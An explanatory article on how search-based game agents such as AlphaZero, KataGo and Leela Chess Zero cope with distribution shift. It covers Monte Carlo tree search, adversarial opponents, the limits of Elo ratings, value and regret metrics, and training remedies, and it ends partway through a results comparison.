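# Robustness of search-based reinforcement learning agents under distribution shift, and how it is tested

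## What is a search-based agent, and what can change after training?

A search-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by exploring possible futures, guided by a trained neural network. Most of what researchers know about the robustness of such agents comes from board games, especially from three programs: AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go; KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program; and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's method. All three play far better than any human, yet KataGo and Leela make gross errors in certain positions, including errors that an amateur would avoid. Many of these errors occur in situations that the agent's training rarely or never produced. Researchers usually call this difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift.

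The basic design goes back at least to 1952, when Alan Turing proposed a chess program with a search that looks ahead and an evaluation that scores the positions it finds (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Deep Blue still had this structure when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both programs used minimax, which looks as far ahead as possible, assumes that both sides choose their best move, and checks every move because one that looks harmless may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead samples lines of play and deliberately leaves some moves out. It worked much better than minimax in Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined this search with deep neural networks, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

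### States, actions, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, such as a chess position together with whose turn it is. An *action* is something the agent may do there, such as a legal move. A *policy*, written π, gives a probability to each action in each state. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which may be zero, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later ones discounted. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give the standard definition of the *value* of a state as the return one should expect from it under a given policy:

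$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The corresponding action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

In board games, the return is just the result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, because there is no reward before the end and no discounting. A chess position has a value of 0.5 if, for example, the player wins from it three times in four and otherwise loses, or wins half the time and otherwise draws. The value also depends on who is playing, so a position that is a theoretical win may still have a low value under a policy that never finds the winning move.

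### How AlphaZero chooses one move

AlphaZero's network takes in a position s and returns a pair (**p**, v). The vector **p** is the network policy, or prior, which gives the probability of each move before any search. The number v is the value estimate, a prediction of the final result. Separate code contains the exact rules of the game.

When it is AlphaZero's turn, the current position becomes the root of a tree in which nodes are positions and edges are legal moves. Each edge stores four numbers: the visit count N, the total W of all evaluations passed back through the edge, their mean Q = W/N, and the prior P. This is the notation of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The program runs a fixed number of simulations, called its search budget, and each simulation adds a visit.

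A simulation starts with *selection*. From the root downwards, the program follows the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT (predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant c_puct sets the balance between the two, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves from that position.

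For example, suppose c_puct is 1 and a position has two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 30 visits and a mean of 0.10, and move B has a prior of 0.3, 5 visits and a mean of 0.05. A scores about 0.21 and B about 0.35, so the next simulation goes through B even though A has the higher mean. If that simulation returns an evaluation of −0.31, B's mean drops to −0.01 and its score to about 0.25. This is still higher than A's score, now about 0.22, so B gets another visit.

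*Expansion* and *evaluation* happen when the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position and runs the network on it once. It stores the priors on the new edges, sets their counts and means to zero, and uses v as the estimate of the position's value. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the true result instead. Agents of this family differ slightly at this step. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero treats an unvisited move as a draw, whereas Lc0 starts from the parent position's mean and subtracts a penalty, on the reasoning that moves the search has not yet tried are probably worse.

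In the *backup* step, the program walks back up the path to the root. On each edge, it adds 1 to N, adds the evaluation to W and recomputes Q. It reverses the evaluation's sign at every other level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. When the search budget runs out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into search probabilities, π, by raising each move's count to the power 1/τ and scaling the results to add up to 1.

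The temperature τ controls how random the choice of move is. At τ = 1, a move with 600 of 800 visits has a probability of 0.75. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaZero samples its moves from these probabilities during training to add variety to its games, but plays the most-visited move in matches.

Search makes an agent much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing its highest-probability move without search, reached 3,055 on the Elo rating scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search, the program reached 5,185. The search is also highly selective. In the first AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million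 for the conventional engine Stockfish. AlphaZero compensates by using its network to focus the search on a small part of the tree, so a misleading prior can lead to serious mistakes.

The averaging in the backup step also matters for robustness. Silver and colleagues argued that a neural network's evaluations contain spurious errors, that minimax carries the largest of these up to the root, and that averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel them. This is plausible for errors that vary from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same direction, the average keeps the error, and searching more of those positions does not help. With unlimited search, the method converges to the position's minimax value, but whether this helps in practice depends on how many visits it takes.

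*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind agent that searches in much the same way but uses a learned model, rather than the rules of the game, to predict what follows from each move in its search tree. It queries the real environment about legal moves only at the root of the tree.

### What the network learns from

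AlphaZero starts with random network parameters and learns by self-play, that is, from games against itself. It runs a search at every turn, plays a move, and stores the position together with the search probabilities π. When the game ends, it labels every stored position with the result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

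The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network policy **p** matches the search probabilities π. The third, weighted by c, penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which supply better targets for further training. The first version of AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess and 21 million games of Go.

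The policy and value predictions are trained on different kinds of targets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that each position's policy target is available as soon as the search finishes, while its value target is available only when the game ends. The game's result, z, then becomes the value target for every position in the game, including those before the decisive mistake. Because z comes from the agent playing against itself, it may differ from the result under best play. No term in the loss requires the two predictions to agree.

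Only positions that actually occurred in a self-play game enter the training data. Positions that the search looked at but the game never reached affect the data only through the visit counts. Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, so self-play can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Even if each of the 21 million games had lasted 722 moves, the cap that DeepMind set for AlphaGo Zero, the total would be about 15 billion positions. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that search makes learning feasible by reducing the set of states the agent meets, and that the network then has to generalise to all the states that search skipped.

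DeepMind built some variety into AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Random noise made up a quarter of the prior at the root of each search, and for the first 30 moves the program sampled moves in proportion to their visit counts. After that, it always chose the most-visited move. Training used only the most recent 500,000 games, so if self-play stopped producing a kind of position, that kind would eventually disappear from the training data.

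Errors can compound in such a loop. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes that errors in the policy or the value affect the search results that become the next training targets. Search can correct these errors when it finds a strong reply that the prior had given a low probability. But according to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preference may produce many positions and little new information about which moves are good.

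### Four kinds of shift

The simplest shift involves *legal positions that play rarely reaches*. The tester keeps the rules and the opponent the same but sets up a position that the agent has rarely or never met. Grupen and colleagues tested every legal state in noughts and crosses, which is small enough to make this possible. Their AlphaZero agent played the game perfectly, but its value estimates were badly wrong in many states, especially those it had rarely or never visited. A perfect player avoids most of the game's positions, so an agent that trains against itself sees few of the positions that only bad play leads to.

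An *unfamiliar opponent* can lead the agent into such positions without anyone setting them up. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent whose only purpose is to beat one particular agent, against KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it could only place stones or pass, like any player, and it lost to human amateurs. The board and rules were the same as in KataGo's training, but the distribution of positions was different because the opponent made moves that KataGo would not have made against itself and steered towards groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. An agent in a two-player game can therefore face distribution shift even when the board and rules are fixed, because the opponent is part of its environment and chooses half the moves.

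*The rules or layout* of the environment can change after training. Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero to cross a small grid maze with two walls, each with a gap in it, and then moved the gaps. In such a test, the search runs on the new map, so every simulated step is correct, but the network learned its priors and value estimates on the old one. The agent has the information it needs to find the new route, but whether it does so in time depends on how quickly the search can outweigh the network's outdated estimates.

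The last kind of change alters only how a situation is *represented*. Rotating a chess position that has no pawns and no possibility of castling produces an equivalent position, so its evaluation should stay the same. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, with 400 search nodes per evaluation. The researchers generated 200,000 random pawnless positions, rotated and reflected each one, and recorded the largest difference between its evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

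Training may explain part of this. AlphaGo Zero was trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each Go position, but AlphaZero was not, because the rules of chess are asymmetric. However, the rotated boards in this test were also unusual, since pawnless positions like these are rare in master games. When Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from a database of real games and swapped the two players' set-ups, only 0.4% of the evaluations changed by more than 0.05. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, which takes the worst result from several transformations instead of the result from just one. The swap is also probably an easy case, because AlphaZero-style programs already give the network the board from the perspective of the player to move.

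Tests of this kind also depend on the two states being equivalent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models that evaluate chess positions, notes that a left-right mirror image of a position is equivalent to the original only when neither side can still castle, because the reflection puts the kings on the wrong file.

The four kinds of change overlap in practice. An adversary exploits rarely reached positions, and a synthetic board may be both unusual and rotated. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. Adding every rotation to the training data should help with rotated boards, but there is no reason to expect it to help against an adversary.

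### Average strength, novel situations and the worst case

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) uses "robustness" in a fairly mild sense. It reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. To verify AlphaZero's robustness, the researchers played further matches from common human openings and from the openings of a computer championship, and AlphaZero won those matches too. This is good evidence of broad strength, but AlphaZero had often played the common human openings in training, and Stockfish was designed to play good chess, not to find AlphaZero's blind spots.

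Some notation helps to separate the questions. Let e(s) be the size of the agent's error in state s, D the distribution of states in ordinary play, and D′ some other distribution, such as the states of a changed maze. Then:

- average-case performance depends on the mean of e(s) over D;
- performance in novel situations depends on the mean of e(s) over D′;
- worst-case performance depends on the largest e(s) that anyone can bring about.

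A good score on the first measure does not guarantee a good score on the others. States that D almost never produces add almost nothing to the mean, even if the agent makes large errors in them. But an opponent who can steer the game towards those states makes them common. The second measure means little without a specified D′, because an agent may cope with moved walls but fail on unusual endgames.

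Some opponent could in principle beat any existing Go agent, because perfect play is out of reach in a game of that size. Exploitability measures this worst case as how much the best possible opponent gains against the agent beyond the game's value under perfect play. Nobody can compute it for Go, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their attack took as well as how often it won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turned the same idea into three requirements for a robust Go agent. It should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a large amount of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during play.

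Self-play does not guarantee that Go programs will do well by these standards, although there were good reasons to expect that they would. The opponent is always trying to beat the agent, so training should expose and fix easy exploits. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover the programs that people actually build. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the programs' weaknesses, because an agent whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little and settle into a way of judging positions that neither side tests. They reached this view mainly by ruling out another explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

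The results against KataGo also show that a single rating scale cannot always represent which players beat which. KataGo beats human professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, even though amateurs lose to professionals.

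## How are playing strength, value error and policy quality measured?

Win rates and Elo ratings measure an agent's results over whole games. Researchers can learn little from them about where the agent goes wrong, so they also test it on single positions, measuring how far its value estimate is from the position's true value or how much value its chosen move loses compared with the best move. Each of these measures is an average over some set of opponents or states, and the same agent can look reliable or fragile depending on the set.

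### Win rates and their margin of error

The score in a match is the number of wins plus half the number of draws, divided by the number of games. For robustness, the loss rate is often more informative. Suppose an agent plays 50 games against some opponent and loses none. The observed loss rate is zero, and the usual textbook margin of error is also zero, because its formula uses the observed rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this problem. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of no losses in 50 independent games is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 2.5% at

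$$p = 1-0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.071$$

The 95% interval for the loss rate therefore runs from 0 to about 7%. The agent would have to play 368 games without a loss to bring the upper limit below 1%. AlphaZero's 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish give an interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%.

The calculation assumes independent games. Two deterministic programs that always start from the same position will repeat the same game, so playing 50 games gives no more information than playing one. Testers therefore vary the openings. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the programs play each opening twice with colours reversed, so that neither benefits from getting the easier side. Chance also affects training, because two networks trained in the same way can have different faults. Tamassia and Böhmer trained ten networks for their maze experiments, ran each of them ten times, and computed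 the standard error across the ten networks. They were right not to treat the 100 runs as independent, since runs of the same network share its faults.

Even a correctly computed confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the results. However many games an agent plays against one opponent, it may still lose every game to a different opponent.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating condenses results against many opponents into one number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

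$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 0.91. In the original system, a player's rating changes after each game by K(S − E), where S is the actual score (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected score and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. Researchers who already have all the results can instead fit the ratings in one step, so that each player's total expected score equals their total actual score. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Game Arena* for language models playing chess, and resampled the games to get a 95% interval for each rating.

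Only differences between ratings affect the prediction, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network that plays without search and entered it on the website Lichess, where it was rated 2,299 against other programs and 2,895 against humans. A player that wins every game has no finite rating. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) solves this by adding one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating.

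Elo also doesn't show how often a player loses. AlphaZero's 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish give it a score of 57.45%, or a lead of 52 Elo points. A program that won 57.45% of its games and lost the rest would have the same lead but lose about 70 times as often.

### Results that one rating cannot represent

The Elo formula multiplies odds. If A beats B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C three times in four, Elo predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten (9 to 1). Real players may not follow this rule, and Elo can then rank them in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that this can happen even when one player is clearly the best. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. If all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by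 their total score. Playing each opponent once, A expects 1.10 points and B expects 1.40, so Elo ranks B above A even though A wins most of their games.

The more serious problem is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such results are *non-transitive*. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, which predicts an even contest between any two of them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines a real cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat the program Zen in all of their games, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. With two extra numbers per program to represent cyclic effects, the model predicted all three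 favourites correctly.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, put this in general terms. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w, for example as the logarithm of the odds that v wins. A game is transitive if some rating function f gives

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

and cyclic if each agent's results average zero over all opponents, so that wins against some are balanced by losses to others. They proved that every two-player zero-sum game in which both sides choose from the same set of agents is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part. Elo represents only the transitive part. This also matters for self-play, since an agent that learns to beat its latest version may become worse against other opponents.

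It is less clear how much this matters for strong agents. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that cycles are most common at middling strength and become rarer towards the top. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but their proof uses artificial players that identify their strategies to each other through a code in their first stones, after which one loses on purpose. To test the idea on more natural players, they generated about 1,000 search programs of varying strength for each of several games, and found the pattern they expected. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in game records from xiangqi (Chinese chess).

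The cycle of KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs does not fit this picture well, since it includes a superhuman program and two much weaker players. This is probably because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled general-purpose search programs, none of which had trained to beat one particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper that an agent that looks dominated in the observed population may belong to a cycle that nobody has observed yet. A tournament among ordinary programs therefore cannot rule out the existence of an opponent like the one that beat KataGo.

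If the pool does contain such an opponent, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves. Suppose an agent scores 50% against opponents of its own strength but always loses to an adversary rated 1,000 points lower, and hold the other players' ratings fixed. The agent's rating falls by about 7 points if 1 of its 100 games is against the adversary, and by about 1,000 if 50 are. Similarly, adding many copies of a player that an agent beats raises the agent's rating.

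The safest remedy is to publish the full table of head-to-head results, with enough games per pair to make false cycles unlikely. If three equally strong players play one decisive game per pair, the results form a cycle one time in four. Even a full table covers only the players in it, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Elo separately from exploitability.

### Value error depends on the choice of states

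The squared value error of a state s is

$$e(s)=\left(v(s)-V^*(s)\right)^2$$

where v is the network's estimate and V* is the true result under best play: 1, 0 or −1. The error ranges from 0 to 4. It exceeds 1 only when the estimate has the wrong sign, that is, when the network favours the side that is actually losing. In small games, a solver can supply V*. In larger ones, researchers have to rely on an examiner, a stronger agent or larger search that stands in for the true answer.

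Value error has a different meaning when it is measured against the results of actual games instead of V*. If an agent wins three-quarters of its games from a theoretically won position and loses the rest, an estimate of 0.5 exactly matches its average result. The mean squared error against those results is still 0.75, because each game ends in 1 or −1. Against V*, which is 1 here, the squared error is 0.25. A network can therefore have a high training loss without making any avoidable error, and the "value loss" reported in two studies may refer to different quantities.

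The choice of states has an even larger effect. The following invented example has six legal states, two of which never occur in self-play.

| State | Share of self-play | True value | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C | 9% | −1 | −0.7 | 0.09 |
| D | 1% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| E | 0% | 1 | −0.6 | 2.56 |
| F | 0% | −1 | 0.9 | 3.61 |

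The network's average error is 0.03 when states are weighted by how often they occur in self-play, which is the relevant figure for games against similar opponents. The average is 1.11 when all legal states are weighted equally, which is relevant to positions set up at random. It is 3.09 over the states where the error exceeds 1, which measures how severe the failures are once someone has found them.

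The third kind of average is easy to misread. Grupen and colleagues collected, from two games, endgame states in which AlphaZero's error was above 1, so the average over those states had to be above 1 as well, however rare they were. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. If a tester picks states that one network misjudges and evaluates a second network on them, the second will tend to look better even if it is no better overall, because some of the states it misjudges are not in the set.

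Averaging value error over self-play can also hide that it falls on some kinds of states and rises on others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared AlphaZero agents' value estimates in Connect Four with a solver's answers. The error tended to be higher on rarer states, although these were easier for the solver. In the seed-capturing game Oware, larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones on late positions but less accurate on early ones, and playing strength fell beyond a certain network size. As the largest network trained, its average error kept falling, but its error on early positions eventually rose. Neumann and Gros consider early positions much more important because even an unguided search can find the right move near the end of the game.

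*Calibration* is a weaker requirement than a small error. A network is calibrated if, for each value it gives, the average result of the positions with that value equals the value. Testers check this by sorting positions into bins by estimate and comparing the average estimate in each bin with the average result. A useless network can pass this test. If half the test positions are wins and half are losses, a network that gives every position a value of 0 is perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is 1 on every position. A network that is calibrated on ordinary games may also be miscalibrated on unusual positions, where over- and underestimates need not cancel.

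### Best-move accuracy and regret

The simplest measure of a policy is how often its preferred move is the best one. Ruoss and colleagues counted the positions in which their network chose Stockfish's top move. When several moves tied for best, they arbitrarily counted one as correct, so a network could be marked wrong for choosing an equally good move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer* that, for this reason among others, the highest accuracy a network can reach on their chess data is well below 100%.

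Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. *Regret* measures what a mistake costs:

$$\text{regret}(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of playing move a in position s and then playing perfectly. Consider two agents that both find the best move in 90% of positions. If each of the first agent's mistakes has a regret of 0.02, its average regret is 0.002. If each of the second agent's mistakes turns a win into a loss, a regret of 2, its average regret is 0.2, a hundred times as much. The largest regret should also be reported separately, because a rare blunder barely affects the mean.

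The unit used to measure regret also matters. Chess engines usually express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these to winning chances with a standard formula. Under this formula, a mistake that takes a player from level to one pawn behind lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41%, while one that takes a player from ten pawns ahead to nine lowers it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. Both mistakes would have the same regret in centipawns.

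Regret also does not measure how hard a position is to play. In a lost position, every move has zero regret, even the one that makes the opponent's task easiest. A trivial draw and a draw that requires twenty precise moves have the same value under best play, so choosing the harder one adds no regret. When V* comes from an examiner, the examiner's errors affect the measured regret.

### Separate scores for the network and the full agent

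Researchers can test a search-based agent in three ways. The agent can play the move its policy network considers most probable, play the legal move that leads to the position with the best value estimate, or run its full search, which uses both the policy and the value estimates. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in all three ways, with 400 simulations per move for the full search. They counted a chess puzzle as solved only if the agent found the entire sequence of moves.

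| Agent | Measure | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

AlphaZero's policy fails on 44% of the puzzles, and the full agent fails on about 4%. Testing only the full agent would miss most of the policy's errors, which could reappear whenever the search budget is small or the search goes wrong. The policy's score alone, however, would greatly understate how well the agent plays. The value player has an advantage over the policy in this comparison because it looks one move ahead and evaluates some 20 to 30 positions, while the policy evaluates only one.

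Improvements to the network carry over only partly to the full agent. Monroe and colleagues compared a new network for Leela with an older one of similar size. The new one was 278 Elo points stronger as a policy player and 298 points stronger as a value player. Inside the complete engine, the gain was more than 100 points but apparently much smaller than these, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the matches used different opponents and conditions. Search may already have been correcting many of the older network's mistakes. Any score for a full agent should therefore be reported with the search budget, and a claim that training has fixed a fault should be tested on the network without search.

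### Measuring disagreement between policy and value

Scoring the policy and value predictions separately can also show that they contradict each other. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela's policy gives a losing move, a2–a4, a probability of 50.4%, while its value network correctly rates the winning move, c3–c4, at a 90.3% chance of winning.

Grupen and colleagues proposed a number for this policy-value misalignment, which they found in AlphaZero. They first turn the value estimates into a policy. If s′_a is the state after move a, and v(s′_a) is its estimated value for the player who made the move, the value-based policy is a softmax:

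$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Misalignment is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π_p and this value-based one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Here, π_p is the policy after search, computed from visit counts, so the result also depends on the search budget and the temperature.

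A simple case exposes a flaw in the measure. Take a position with one winning move and eight losing ones, and a flawless network that values the winning move at 1 and the others at −1. Its policy puts all its probability on the winning move. There is no disagreement here, so the measure ought to be zero. But the softmax gives the winning move a probability of only

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+8e^{-1}}\approx 0.48$$

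and the divergence is −ln 0.48, or about 0.73. Because the values lie between −1 and 1, no move can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of another, and the eight bad moves together outweigh the good one. The flawless score also changes with the number of moves. It is 0.13 with one losing move and 3.9 with 360, about as many as on an empty Go board.

Worse, bad play can score better than flawless play on this measure. If the values stay correct but the policy chooses among the nine moves at random, the agent loses eight times in nine, yet its divergence is only 0.31, less than half the flawless agent's. Divergence does rise when the policy is confidently wrong, reaching 2.73 if all the probability is on one losing move. Researchers can therefore use divergence to compare models on the same states, provided that their policies are about equally decisive, but not as an absolute scale.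 A fall in the average may mean that policy and value agree more often, or just that the policy has become less certain.

Dividing the values by a small constant would sharpen the softmax, but the result would then depend on the constant. A more direct check is regret under the network's own values, which is the highest value available minus the average value of the moves the policy plays. It is 0 for the flawless agent, 1.78 for the random policy and 2 for the confidently wrong one. Neither measure shows whether the policy or the value is wrong, and both measures can be perfect when the policy and the value share the same mistake.

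### The drop under changed conditions

Researchers usually measure the effect of a shift by comparing an agent's performance in its training conditions with its performance in the new ones. In tasks without an opponent, they often use the discounted return as the measure. Tamassia and Böhmer gave their maze agents a return of 0.95^t for reaching the goal after t steps, and zero if they had not reached it after 100 steps.

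This measure combines speed and success in one number. The shortest conceivable route across the 8 × 8 grid takes 14 steps and earns 0.49. An agent that always takes 28 steps earns 0.24, and an agent that takes 14 steps half the time and otherwise never arrives earns the same on average. Only a separate success rate would show that the second agent is much less reliable.

The change may also make the task harder. Suppose an agent earns 0.49 on its old map and 0.10 on a new one, where the shortest route takes 28 steps. Its score drops by 0.39, but even a perfect agent's score would have dropped by 0.25. The remaining 0.14 is due to this agent's failure to adapt.

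In larger tasks nobody knows the perfect score, so the best available reference is a second agent, trained on the changed task with the same method and the same amount of computation. If the second agent does well where the first fails, the task is learnable and the first agent failed to transfer. If both fail, the method or the search budget may be too weak for the new task. Tamassia and Böhmer trained agents separately on two of their four mazes, which makes this comparison possible for those two layouts. Grupen and colleagues did something similar for value error in noughts and crosses, training an extra AlphaZero agent from random legal positions to see how small the error becomes when the agent visits every state many times.

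## What do positions with known answers reveal?

Solvers have worked out the exact value of every position in small games such as noughts and crosses, in chess endgames with up to seven pieces, and in some specially constructed Go endgames. A tester can check an agent directly on these positions, without relying on a stronger program. These checks show that an agent can get perfect results in its usual games and still badly misjudge many positions that don't come up in them.

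### Every legal position in noughts and crosses

In 2023, Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three solved games: noughts and crosses, the same game on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four. The agent trained on 500,000 games of noughts and crosses, 1.75 million of the 4×4 version and 7.5 million of Connect Four. It used 25 simulations per move in the first two games and 50 in Connect Four.

The noughts-and-crosses agent played 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent, across five random seeds, sometimes moving first and sometimes second. It quickly learned to draw, which is the best possible result against perfect play. The researchers then ran its value network on every legal position and compared the estimates with the true values. Many squared errors were above 1, and a second cluster lay above 3.5. A squared error of 3.5 means the estimate is off by 1.87 on a scale that is 2 wide, so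 the network rates a won position as almost certainly lost, or the reverse.

In positions that training had rarely or never reached, the average error was 1.44. A network that gave every position a value of 0 would do better, because its error would be 1 on wins and losses and 0 on draws, so its average would be at most 1.

In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Grupen (2023) describes such faults as "disguised by search" in his dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. In a game this short, many simulations reach the end, where the true result replaces the network's estimate. In a larger game, fewer simulations get that far, so search protects less against these faults.

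### Forcing the agent into neglected positions

The other two games have too many positions to test them all, so Grupen and colleagues needed a way to find the neglected ones. They let the trained agent search as usual, but made it play the move with the lowest search probability. Repeating this throughout a game leads to positions that sensible play avoids. They ran 100,000 such self-play games, took the endgame positions, whose true results they could still compute, and kept every distinct one with a value error above 1.

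This produced 10,241 positions on the 4×4 board, with a mean error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with a mean error of 2.36. On the 4×4 board, three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged the positions, which suggests that the fault lies in the training method rather than in one network. The counts don't show how common the errors are, because they leave out the endgame positions that the agent judged correctly. The positions also come from games in which both sides play very badly, and a real opponent would have to reach them without ruining its own chances.

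### Two changes to training

Grupen and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, *value-informed selection* (VIS), changes how the agent picks moves in self-play:

1. The agent runs its normal search, which gives a probability for each move.
2. It also runs the value network on the position after each legal move, and turns these values into a second set of probabilities.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a fixed threshold, it samples its move from the search probabilities, and otherwise from the value-based ones.

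This probably helps because it exposes the value network's mistakes. If the network overrates the position after some move, the agent will sometimes play that move, and the game's result then helps correct the estimate.

The second remedy, *value-informed symmetric augmentation* (VISA), changes the training data. For each position in a self-play game, the program generates equivalent positions by rotating or reflecting the board or swapping the players' pieces. (Only some of these work in Connect Four, where discs fall.) It evaluates them all but stores only the original and the one whose value differs most from the original's, which takes less memory than storing every version. For example, if the network gives a position 0.6, its quarter turn 0.5 and its mirror image −0.7, the program stores the original and the mirror image. It labels both with the game's result, reversing the sign if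 it has swapped the pieces.

The researchers compared standard AlphaZero with the combined method, VISA-VIS:

| Positions | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, neglected | Value error | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4, selected | Value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4, selected | Policy-value misalignment | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four, selected | Value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, selected | Policy-value misalignment | 0.98 | 0.43 |

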